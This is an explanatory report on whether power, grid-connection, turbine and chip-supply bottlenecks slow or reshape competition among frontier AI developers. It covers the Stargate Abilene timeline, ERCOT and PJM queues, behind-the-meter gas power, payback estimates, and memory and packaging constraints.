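# Do physical infrastructure bottlenecks slow competitive racing among frontier AI developers?

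## What is the race, and why does it depend on power, chips and buildings?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In December 2026 the clearest examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta (through its Superintelligence Labs) and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX). These are the five developers in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are not far behind. All of them need electricity, specialized chips and very large buildings, which take months or years to obtain. Some observers expect these waits to slow the competition, while others expect them mainly to decide who can stay in it.

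The developers compete for several things, and success at one helps with the others. A more capable model attracts customers, and the revenue they bring makes investors willing to put up more capital. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gave it the means to secure more computing capacity. Capacity also helps with hiring. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, recruited leading researchers in 2025, he offered them enormous pay and promised "industry-leading levels of compute".

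Rivalry of this sort is ordinary business. It becomes racing when each developer moves faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if its rivals were not close. A company is racing if it cuts a month from its safety testing because a rival is about to release a model, but not if it builds quickly because customers are queuing for its product. The definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe when a developer would have released a model without a close rival. Huge spending on data centers shows that developers want capacity, but it does not prove that they are racing.

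### What the developers do with computing capacity

Compute is the computing capacity a developer uses to train models, run experiments and serve users. Training is the long calculation in which a model learns patterns from data. A recent frontier model takes around 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Serving users, which engineers call inference, takes far fewer operations per request, but ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion users.

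Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went on trial runs at various scales, generating synthetic training data and other research. The pattern is similar at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final runs took about 23% and 12% of research compute spending. The shares of actual calculation probably differ from these shares of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

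Inference is the other main use of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between research and inference. It also estimates, based on press reports, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference that year, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

Developers use their chips for experiments and for serving customers as well as for training runs. If a developer's new data center opens six months late, it can run fewer experiments or limit what customers may use, and give those chips to training its next model. Running fewer experiments slows later research, and limiting customers loses revenue now, so the delay still hurts the developer, but it may not change the model's release date.

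### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

A data center's size can be measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, of electric power it can draw. One gigawatt is about the demand of a million American homes. A figure in gigawatts should state whether it refers to IT power, which covers the chips and the equipment directly around them, or facility power, which adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts facility power at typically 1.3 times IT power. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, is 0.8 GW by IT power and 1.2 GW by facility power, and both numbers are quoted. Both measure capacity, and Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity.

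An H100-equivalent is the peak computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Newer chips count for more than one. Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, or about 127,000 H100-equivalents.

Gigawatts don't convert to H100-equivalents at a fixed rate, because each chip generation does more work per watt. The Abilene campus has about 0.8 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt of facility power. For OpenAI's later campus in Shackelford County, Texas, the projections in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) imply about 2.1 million per gigawatt. OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, while the power capacity of its data centers roughly tripled each year, to 1.9 GW. A delay measured in gigawatts can therefore overstate the loss of compute if the late site opens with better chips than originally planned.

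### From bare land to a training run

Abilene is the best-documented case of how a site is built. It is the first campus of Stargate, a $500 billion program of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment firm SoftBank. According to *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025), Lancium supplies the land and the power infrastructure, Crusoe puts up the buildings, and Oracle and OpenAI fill them with computers.

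Plans for the campus began well before OpenAI was involved. In December 2021, CoinDesk (2021) reported that Lancium had signed a $2.4 billion development deal with the city and the county for a campus that would focus on bitcoin mining, starting at 200 megawatts (MW), with room for more than 1 GW. The city annexed more than 800 acres for the project that year, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, and a 200 MW substation, which steps grid power down to a usable voltage, followed in 2022. The site therefore already had land and an initial supply of power when demand for AI data centers took off.

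A developer without such a site has to begin with those two steps. Local land-use review must often finish before construction can start, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*. The rules can also change at short notice. In April 2026, for example, Oklahoma City's council passed an emergency moratorium on new data center applications, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*. That guide recommends checking land approvals and power before committing to much else.

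Crews began clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The main financing followed in October 2024, when Crusoe (2024) announced a $3.4 billion joint venture to fund the first two buildings. A single large cloud tenant had already leased both buildings in full, so investors had a guaranteed customer, which helps explain why the financing came after work began. Money could still become a bottleneck elsewhere. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data center investment has outgrown company balance sheets and now depends on investor sentiment in capital markets. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, however, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

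From then on, most of the work ran in parallel. In March 2025, with the first two buildings unfinished, Crusoe started on six more. Contractors were also installing gas turbines and a second, 1 GW substation. Oracle delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips in June 2025, and in July OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) announced that early training and inference workloads were running there. The first training work thus began about fourteen months after land clearing, while most of the campus was still under construction. The first building reached full operation around late September 2025, and the other seven followed over the next year or so. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came into use around November 1, 2026. insideHPC's *Crusoe Expands AI Data Center Campus in Abilene to 1.2 GW* (2025) gave the original target for the whole campus as mid-2026.

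Some steps cannot overlap, because technicians need a roof, working cooling and live power before they can bring racks of chips into use. When Epoch AI dates sites from satellite images, it allows 150 days between a finished roof and first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It pushes the date back if the cooling or power equipment is missing. Construction can start before every permit is granted, which saves time but risks stranding the investment if a permit never comes. In Shackelford County, construction was well under way before the site's power supplier had permission for a full-sized gas plant. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW...* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the supplier's earlier permit covered less than half of what the campus needs, and that the full one arrived in November 2026, after a two-month statewide pause.

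Put roughly, and ignoring the fact that big sites open in phases:

opening date = the latest of (building ready, power ready, chips delivered) + installation time

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the building takes 14 months including land approvals, the chips 10 and the power 36, and that installation then takes 5. The site opens in month 41, even if the chips arrive twice as fast. If the power takes 18 months, the site opens in month 23. If the power takes only 10, the site opens in month 19, and the building now determines the date. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given moment, so more of the others would not help. Relieving one constraint soon makes another binding, as happens here when the power arrives before the building is finished.

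Lead time is the time between committing to an input and being able to use it, and its measured length depends on the starting point. OpenAI's first workloads at Abilene came fourteen months after land clearing but about three and a half years after Lancium's deal with the city. OpenAI in effect bought a place where somebody else had already gone through the early stages, and the number of such places is limited. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), which calls grid connectivity the binding constraint, a grid connection takes 4 to 10 years in many regions, while planning and building the data center itself takes 2 to 3. Yet xAI, using gas turbines, brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The binding constraint depends on the site and the builder.

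### Pace, intensity and the field of competitors

A bottleneck could slow the pace of AI progress, delaying the date when anyone first reaches a given capability. It could lower the intensity of the competition, meaning the pressure on each developer to hurry or skimp on safety. Or it could change the field, meaning how many developers compete at the frontier and which ones. People often use evidence for one of these effects to argue for another.

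Suppose three developers plan to release comparable models in June, September and December, and, for simplicity, that compute sets those dates. If a shortage of electrical transformers delays all three by six months, the releases move to December, March and June. The frontier advances half a year later, but the releases are still three months apart, so the developer in second place has about as much reason to cut corners as before. The same companies are also still competing, provided that they can all afford the wait.

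Suppose instead that the shortage hits only the developer in second place, whose local utility cannot connect its new campus. The leader still releases in June, so the frontier does not slow. The leader's nearest rival is now six months behind instead of three, which gives the leader some room to test more carefully if it chooses. The delayed company, now due in March and in third place, has a stronger motive to shorten its testing. It may also lose customers, and then researchers and investors, until it drops out of the race. A news report of a six-month data center delay could describe either case.

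### Brake or filter

One view is that physical limits slow the race because spending more money can speed some things up only slightly. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes tighter supply chains for gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips, along with strained planning systems, and concludes that these bottlenecks limit how fast data centers can expand in the near term. Capital spending by the largest technology companies has surged, but the central outlook for data center electricity demand to 2030 in IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) stays close to the previous year's because of the bottlenecks. If capability depends on compute, slower building should mean slower progress. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) lists an energy bottleneck among the reasons progress might slow or plateau by 2030, though it also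 treats continued or much faster progress as plausible.

The opposing view is that the limits mostly shift advantage to whoever has capital. Computing hardware accounts for about $30 billion of the roughly $44 billion it costs to build a gigawatt of server power, so, as Ostrovsky argues, a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay extra for power. Developers already do this. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites rely on on-site gas plants to avoid the queue for a grid connection, which likely saves time but costs more. A rich developer can also rent a data center instead of building one. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of its Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor. The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so there are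 many other users they can outbid.

Industry-wide delays are weak evidence about the few companies at the head of every queue, so the argument that bottlenecks slow the race needs evidence that these leaders are getting less compute than they otherwise would have. The opposing argument, that leaders can use their capital to outbid other users, needs evidence that they can keep growing after absorbing most of the capacity others now use, because outbidding redistributes capacity without adding any.

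## How long does electricity take, and can developers avoid the wait?

Getting a grid connection often takes longer than constructing the building it serves, so electricity is an obvious candidate for slowing the race. The term "interconnection queue" refers to two separate lines. Power plants wait in one for permission to feed electricity into the grid, and large users, including data centers, wait in the other for permission to draw it out. Delays in either line can hold up a data center, because a utility that is short of generating capacity may put off a new customer until someone builds another plant.

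### From application to connection

The steps for connecting to the grid are roughly the same on every major American grid, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A developer applies, naming a site and a size. The grid operator then does a system impact study, simulating the grid at peak demand with the new project attached, looking for equipment that would overload, and pricing the upgrades that would prevent this. The developer sees the price and decides whether to continue. Almost 40% of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came at this point. If the developer continues, the operator works out how to physically connect the project and quotes those costs too. The developer can then sign an interconnection agreement, after which the utility starts the upgrades.

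Withdrawals can disrupt projects further back in the queue. When a project needs a grid upgrade, the operator includes that upgrade in the model it uses to study later projects. Suppose a solar farm is due to pay for a new line, and the operator finds that the line has ample room for the next project. If the solar farm drops out, nobody builds the line, and the operator has to study the second project again. The second developer may then have to pay for the upgrade. In one extreme case, a restudy raised the upgrade costs of a 242 MW wind project from $33.5 million to $99 million after the project was running. Operators now study projects in groups, which spreads the costs and makes a single withdrawal less disruptive, but the backlog has kept growing.

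The median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figure that plants that came online in 2025 took a median of five years from request to operation. The two grids that matter most for data centers are PJM, the country's largest, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, and ERCOT, which supplies about 90% of Texas's electricity. Carbon Direct's *AI Meets the Grid* (2026) found that active generation and storage projects had been waiting three to four years in the parts of both grids where data center demand is growing. Their full waits will be longer because they are still in line.

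Many proposed power plants never get built. PJM has processed more than 300 GW of proposed projects since 2020, but only 103 GW reached a signed agreement, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Backlog Still Clouds New Power Outlook* (2026). In *US Grid Constraints*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) count about 24 GW of PJM projects that had signed agreements but collapsed before operating, largely because of problems with permits, supply chains or financing. PJM accepted no new plant requests for four years. When it started accepting them again in 2026, it received 811, totaling 220 GW, according to Zhang's *More than 800 generation projects seek to connect to PJM* (2026).

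These figures are all for power plants. The waits of large users are less well documented, and much of the evidence is dates that utilities promised and then moved. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a utility that agrees to supply, say, 500 MW in 2027, then delays until 2029 because it can't get transformers, high-voltage breakers or network upgrades sooner. The utility often pays no penalty. In PJM, part of the problem is a shortage of generation. PJM expects data centers to add up to about 30 GW of demand between 2025 and 2030, but its auction for 2027–28 generating capacity left it about 6.5 GW short of its reserve target.

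Texas has more room to build, but its queue has become a political matter. ERCOT received 225 new requests from large users in 2025, with a system built for 40 to 50 (Cobler, 2026, *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers*). In June 2026, state regulators approved a process for studying requests in batches, starting with Batch Zero. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott paused all new data center connections to the ERCOT grid pending an audit. The energy research firm BNEF warned that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of demand and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

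Some data centers can connect sooner by accepting less reliable service. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that they may have to choose between waiting years for full service and taking a provisional connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is strained. Under a similar option in ERCOT's new rules, a 150 MW site can connect at full size if it lets ERCOT cut its power to, say, 100 MW whenever the transmission lines are overloaded. Such arrangements could probably free up a good deal of capacity, since engineers size the grid for a few peak hours a year.

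### Why the queue overstates demand

By mid-2026, large users (sites with a peak demand above 75 MW) had asked to draw more than 438 GW from the Texas grid (ERCOT, 2026). Nearly 90% of the requests came from data centers. The grid's record demand, set in August 2023, was 85.5 GW.

Developers are unlikely to build most of the capacity they have requested. An application costs little compared with a data center, and an early place in line is valuable, so developers apply before they have customers and submit the same project in several places. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests from large users in mid-2024, and that the applicants for 68% of it did not control any land. A longer queue gives developers more reason to apply early and in several places, which makes the queue longer still.

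Works in Progress cites a 72% withdrawal rate for connection requests submitted to American grids since 2000. That rate is only a rough guide to what data centers will do, because it probably reflects mainly power plants. Large users did not queue in such numbers before the AI boom. If the same share of ERCOT's large users dropped out, about 123 GW would remain, still well above the record peak. Few have completed the process so far. lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial tally of ERCOT documents, shows that 9.0 GW had approval to switch on in March 2026 and 3.9 GW was operating. These figures don't give a success rate, because many applicants only want power in later years.

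Published totals for ERCOT's large load queue differ, mostly because the queue has grown so fast. It held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By April 2026 it held about 410 GW. Walton's (2026) *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* gives 474 GW for August.

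Other differences come from definitions. Works in Progress gives 143.5 GW for October 2025, but for data centers alone. S&P Global reported 188 GW for August 2025, of which only 82 GW had studies under review. Henry, in *Large Load Update*, gives just over 200 GW "under study" in October 2026, less than half of the summer's total. That figure may exclude requests that ERCOT has not begun to study. Alternatively, the date may be a misprint, since the figure matches the whole queue a year earlier.

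Speculative requests make headline totals a poor measure of how much computing capacity is delayed. These requests still cause delays because the operator has to study them along with the serious ones, and a frontier developer with chips on order can end up behind applicants who have no land. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* describes how ERCOT is trying to fix this by ranking projects on their maturity and their effect on reliability instead of on queue position alone. If that works, it will favor developers who already have sites, money and customers.

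### Turbines, transformers and switchgear

Even an approved connection requires equipment that can take years to arrive. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the lead time for gas turbines at three to four years, compared with a historical norm of about 18 months. Step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the transmission lines, take equally long. As a result, a new gas plant takes at least four years, up from about two. These delays also affect data centers indirectly, because utilities that can't get turbines have less power to promise.

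Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, also from SemiAnalysis, that by September 2026 manufacturers had sold out of many turbines until after 2030. They expect the shortage to shift towards transformers and medium-voltage switchgear, the equipment that controls circuits and cuts off faults. Data centers use the same standardized switchgear inside their electrical systems, so a developer that builds a power plant next to its data center needs switchgear for both.

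Turbine makers have been slow to expand. GE Vernova, one of the three big ones, plans to raise output to 24 GW a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 level. Pandey and colleagues attribute this caution to the industry's history. Turbine orders collapsed after the dot-com boom and again after 2016, and the four Western firms that make the blades are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most from another bust. Makers of gas engines are expanding faster. Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and INNIO expects its yearly output, which was 3.5 GW in 2025, to reach about 10 GW by 2030.

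Some buyers also pay to skip the wait for turbines. Holbrook and colleagues describe a resale market for turbine delivery slots, in which one buyer paid 16% more than the original fixed price, or 46% more once all costs are included. Buyers who pay the premium typically get their turbines within a couple of years instead of five. Some of the sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a data center to power, so turbine orders also overstate real demand.

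### Generating power on site

The main way around the grid queue is behind-the-meter power, which means electricity generated at the data center's own site, on the customer's side of the utility meter. Most of it comes from natural gas. Pandey and colleagues compared the main types of equipment at the end of 2025:

| Equipment | Typical unit | Cost per kilowatt | Lead time and installation |
|---|---|---|---|
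| Aeroderivative turbine (an adapted jet engine) | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months; installs in 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial gas turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months |
| Reciprocating engine (pistons, as in a car or ship) | 3–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months; larger engines take up to 10 months to install |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | $3,000–4,000 | installs in weeks |

Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They cost roughly twice as much as the other options, but they produce little air pollution, which makes permits easier to get. Pandey and colleagues observe that the supplier that can promise an early date tends to win the order, whatever the other specifications. Since then, orders have shifted towards engines, because utilities compete for turbines but have much less interest in engines.

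The best-known case of a developer avoiding the wait is Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. When it opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines on the site. It avoided the manufacturers' queue by renting. Solaris Energy Infrastructure supplied 16 MW turbines small enough to travel on ordinary trucks, and VoltaGrid supplied truck-mounted gas engines. xAI spent money to start earlier, but it still needed the grid connection. It planned to switch to grid power once the transmission upgrades were finished and keep the generators as backup. This method also relied on other companies having machines to rent, which becomes less likely as more developers copy it.

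The chips in a large training run tend to speed up and pause together, which also caused a technical problem in Memphis. The load at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Turbines can't easily follow such swings, which also wear out their shafts, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to smooth the load. A large grid absorbs the swings more easily because thousands of tons of spinning machinery are connected to it.

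Bridge power supplies a site until its grid connection arrives. Abilene has used it too, with ten turbines totaling 360 MW. Other sites will do without the grid for much longer. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, which was close to opening in September 2026, relies on more than five hundred gas engines, and Meta has designed a campus in Ohio never to connect to the PJM grid. Some developers want a little grid power and generate the rest themselves. ERCOT's new rules let a 1,000 MW data center connect if it never draws more than, for example, 100 MW from the grid.

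An off-grid site relies on a single plant, so it needs spare generators to match the grid's reliability. The American grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, which allows for about six hours of outages a year. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a 200 MW data center with 26 engines of 11 MW each. Normally 23 engines run at about 80% of full output, so that if one fails the other 22 can make up the loss, and three stay in reserve for maintenance. At Shackelford, 2.3 GW of generators supply 1.4 GW of IT capacity. Most of the excess covers cooling on hot days, and the rest is spare.

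Developers can save much of that expense by tolerating more outages. Meta aims for only 99% availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows more than three days of downtime a year. Training is well suited to lower availability because large clusters of chips break down often anyway.

### How far can on-site power grow?

Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for behind-the-meter power at AI data centers, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of 2026. They expect about 3 GW of American data center capacity to be running on such power by the end of 2026, though elsewhere in the same article they describe that 3 GW as already running. SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts and project data behind these numbers, so it benefits from interest in the boom, and outsiders can't easily check the count. The 75 GW is also generator capacity, while the 3 GW is IT capacity.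 At Shackelford's ratio, 75 GW of generators would support about 46 GW of IT capacity, which is still about fifteen times the 3 GW.

Turning orders into working plants requires gas, equipment, workers and money. The United States has plenty of gas, but a plant needs a firm contract for delivery to its site and a pipeline, which can also run late. Nexus's planned Hubbard campus has contracted for enough gas to run about 750 MW of engines, but its pending air permit covers 5,230 MW. SemiAnalysis also forecasts a shortage of 288,000 workers in 2027. Gas engines need electricians, and so does the data center next door. Large combined-cycle plants, which use the turbines' exhaust heat to make steam, need boilermakers, and the country has only about 10,200. Fuel cells need none of the scarcest trades, but nobody has yet run them at gigawatt scale.

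Money is the limit that affects developers most unequally. A few million dollars was traditionally enough to pursue a grid connection for a very large site, while an off-grid plant costs around $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Lenders want a customer to sign a long-term contract before they finance the plant, the customer wants a credible opening date before signing, and the builder can't offer one without money for equipment deposits. xAI avoided this deadlock by building a plant for its own use, probably with its investors' money. Most others rely on large data center builders or on specialist firms that own the generators and sell the power. A well-funded frontier developer can break the deadlock by signing first, which a smaller one may be unable to do.

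Forecasts differ on whether on-site power can grow fast enough. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect it to supply well over half of new American data centers from 2028, because they expect the grid's spare capacity to run out by 2027. The insurance broker Howden is more doubtful. It calculates that, at current growth rates, data centers would need to get up to 58% of their power, or roughly 110 GW, from off-grid sources by 2030 to keep to their 2025 share of grid capacity. Arshad (2026), in *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, reports that Howden considers this unlikely. If Howden is right, on-site power will help particular developers but won't close the gap for the industry as a whole.

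### What the wait costs

Developers put up with the expense of on-site power because idle time costs them more. A simple way to see this is to ask how long the computing capacity must run before its revenue matches the cost of the plant:

payback time = cost of the plant ÷ yearly revenue from the capacity it powers

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt used to sell access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year, at gross margins above 90%. With $90 billion of gross profit a year, a developer would recover the plant's $5 billion cost in about 20 days. On this estimate, hardly any price for early power would be too high, since even if the plant cost twice as much, the developer would recover the money in about 40 days.

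OpenAI's finances suggest a much longer payback time. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. If its data center capacity triples again in 2026, from 1.9 GW, it will end the year with 5–6 GW. That would mean $8–10 billion of revenue per gigawatt and a payback time of six or seven months. Pandey and colleagues give a similar figure for an AI cloud in late 2025, $10–12 billion of yearly revenue per gigawatt.

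The estimates differ by a factor of ten or more because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis's figure is for a gigawatt used only to serve paying customers at current prices. OpenAI's average also includes capacity that serves free users, trains models or has only just opened. If half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, as in 2025, and the other half earns all the revenue, each gigawatt in the second half brings in $17–20 billion, and the payback time falls to three or four months. The $100 billion figure can't be typical of a whole company, because at that rate OpenAI's 5 to 6 GW would bring in more than $500 billion a year.

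Payback times also leave out the roughly $30 billion of computing hardware in each gigawatt. If the hardware lasts five years (an assumption made here for illustration), it costs $6 billion a year. At OpenAI's average revenue, subtracting that cost leaves $2–4 billion a year before fuel and staff, and the plant takes between fifteen months and two and a half years to pay for itself. How much this matters depends on whether the developer has already bought the chips. If it has, the money is spent whether or not it waits for the grid, and it loses the full revenue for every month without power. If it hasn't ordered them yet, waiting also postpones paying for them.

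For a developer that already has its chips and earns OpenAI's average revenue, an on-site plant is worth its cost if it lets the data center open more than about half a year sooner. At SemiAnalysis's figure, three weeks sooner would be enough. At OpenAI's average, if a utility delivers power in 2029 instead of 2027, the developer loses $16–20 billion in revenue per gigawatt, more than three times the price of the plant. Either way, a leading developer has good reason to pay the 46% premium for an early turbine. It can outbid most utilities, but this doesn't increase the supply of turbines until the factories expand. A developer with few paying customers would pay the same $5 billion with much less revenue to cover it.

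## How far does chip supply limit the leading developers?

A developer that has power for its data center still needs chips to put in it. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, doesn't manufacture them, and neither do Google and Amazon, which design their own. All three depend on the same few factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and those factories have no spare capacity.

### How companies make an AI chip

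An AI chip starts as a disc of silicon called a wafer. Lithography machines print circuit patterns on it with light, and the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A chip factory, or fab, turns the patterned wafer into logic dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the calculating. The industry labels each generation of this process in nanometers (nm), and newer generations have smaller numbers. AI chips mostly use the 5 nm and 3 nm generations.

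The logic die needs a fast supply of data, which comes from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked in layers beside it. Advanced packaging then joins the logic to the memory, because conventional packaging can't fit enough connections between them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) developed the main method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Finally, manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble the finished chips into servers and racks.

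*Artificial Intelligence: Supply-Chain Chokepoints and the Reach of Industrial Policy* (Akimitsu, 2026) measures concentration along this chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. The score for logic below is a minimum because it counts only TSMC's share. Cloud computing is included for comparison.

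| Step | Suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) only | 10,000 | 1 |
| Leading-edge logic | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 | at most 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; the largest had about 57% in 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Cloud computing | top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7 |

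Server assembly is much less concentrated and probably the easiest step to expand, but it can still cause delays. Overheating in racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips led some buyers to cancel or postpone orders, according to Epoch AI.

### How long new capacity takes

Making a chip in an existing factory is fairly quick. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the logic about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before. Waits are much longer when the factories are full, because upgrading an existing plant takes about two years and building a new one takes four to five.

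TSMC's second fab in Arizona fits the longer figure. TSMC announced it in December 2022 and now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report and transcript of the company's October 2026 earnings call. TSMC can move faster in Taiwan. On the same call, it announced an extra 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production due in the first half of 2028, at most about twenty months later. It already makes chips there, and it may have decided on the new fab well before announcing it. It is also converting some 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, which adds 3 nm capacity sooner but leaves less for 5 nm chips.

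Packaging capacity has expanded much faster. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025.

Memory makers are more constrained because they are short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030, partly because new fabs take so long to build. A new fab also adds less memory than it once did, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses more production resources than ordinary memory and shrinking the circuits no longer increases output as much.

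Manufacturers also have reasons to hold back on new capacity. Lennart Heim, a policy researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, said in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and didn't reach 80% utilization. This is surely an exaggeration for a company with about $126 billion in cash and securities, but an idle fab is very expensive, and fabs operate for longer than most forecasts of AI demand extend. SK Hynix is also hedging by building the shells of new fabs early, then opening the clean rooms in stages and installing equipment only as demand warrants, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

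A chip manufacturer that wants to expand also needs machines for its new factories. TSMC described the supply of equipment as tight in October 2026, when it had nearly 20 factories under construction and planned to spend $60–64 billion that year. Makers of logic and memory chips both buy EUV machines from ASML, so faster expansion by one group can delay the other.

### Which step is tightest?

Epoch AI found that four American chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks that year.

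The packaging share supports that conclusion well, because Epoch AI compared use with estimated capacity and found little left over. The memory share supports it less, because Epoch AI measured supply by the dollar size of the market. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM, so the four would have accounted for most of the spending even during a glut.

Buyers' behavior is better evidence of a memory shortage. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) cites reports that major customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. It dates the packaging bottleneck to late 2024 and early 2025, after which TSMC's expansion eased the shortage and the four designers' share of packaging fell to roughly 80–85%. Memory supply tightened during 2025, even though export controls had just closed the Chinese market and freed supply for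 American buyers. One reason is that each new chip needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice the H200's capacity. Memory therefore rose from 52% to 63% of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

Memory still looks like the tightest bottleneck in chip production in late 2026. On October 28, SK Hynix told investors that its memory output through 2029 was effectively sold out, counting contracts still under negotiation, and that customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Such requests may be inflated, like the requests for power in Texas, because buyers who expect to receive half their order have reason to ask for double. Stronger evidence of a shortage is that some customers are switching from stacks of 12 memory layers to stacks of 8. 董 mentions press reports that Nvidia is one of them. A company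 short of logic dies would want plenty of memory beside each one, whereas accepting shorter stacks to build more chips makes sense if memory is scarcer. SK Hynix itself gives this explanation, but it has an interest in doing so because investors had worried that the switch meant weaker demand.

TSMC was already using most of its advanced capacity in 2025, so although AI designers had only a 12% share, each additional AI wafer largely had to come from another customer. AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new fab, which is why Epoch AI calls logic a softer constraint. But they can't keep doing this for long. If, for illustration, they doubled their wafer use every year while total capacity grew by 20%, their share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, 33% in 2027, 56% in 2028 and 93% in 2029. After that, their wafer use couldn't grow faster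 than total capacity.

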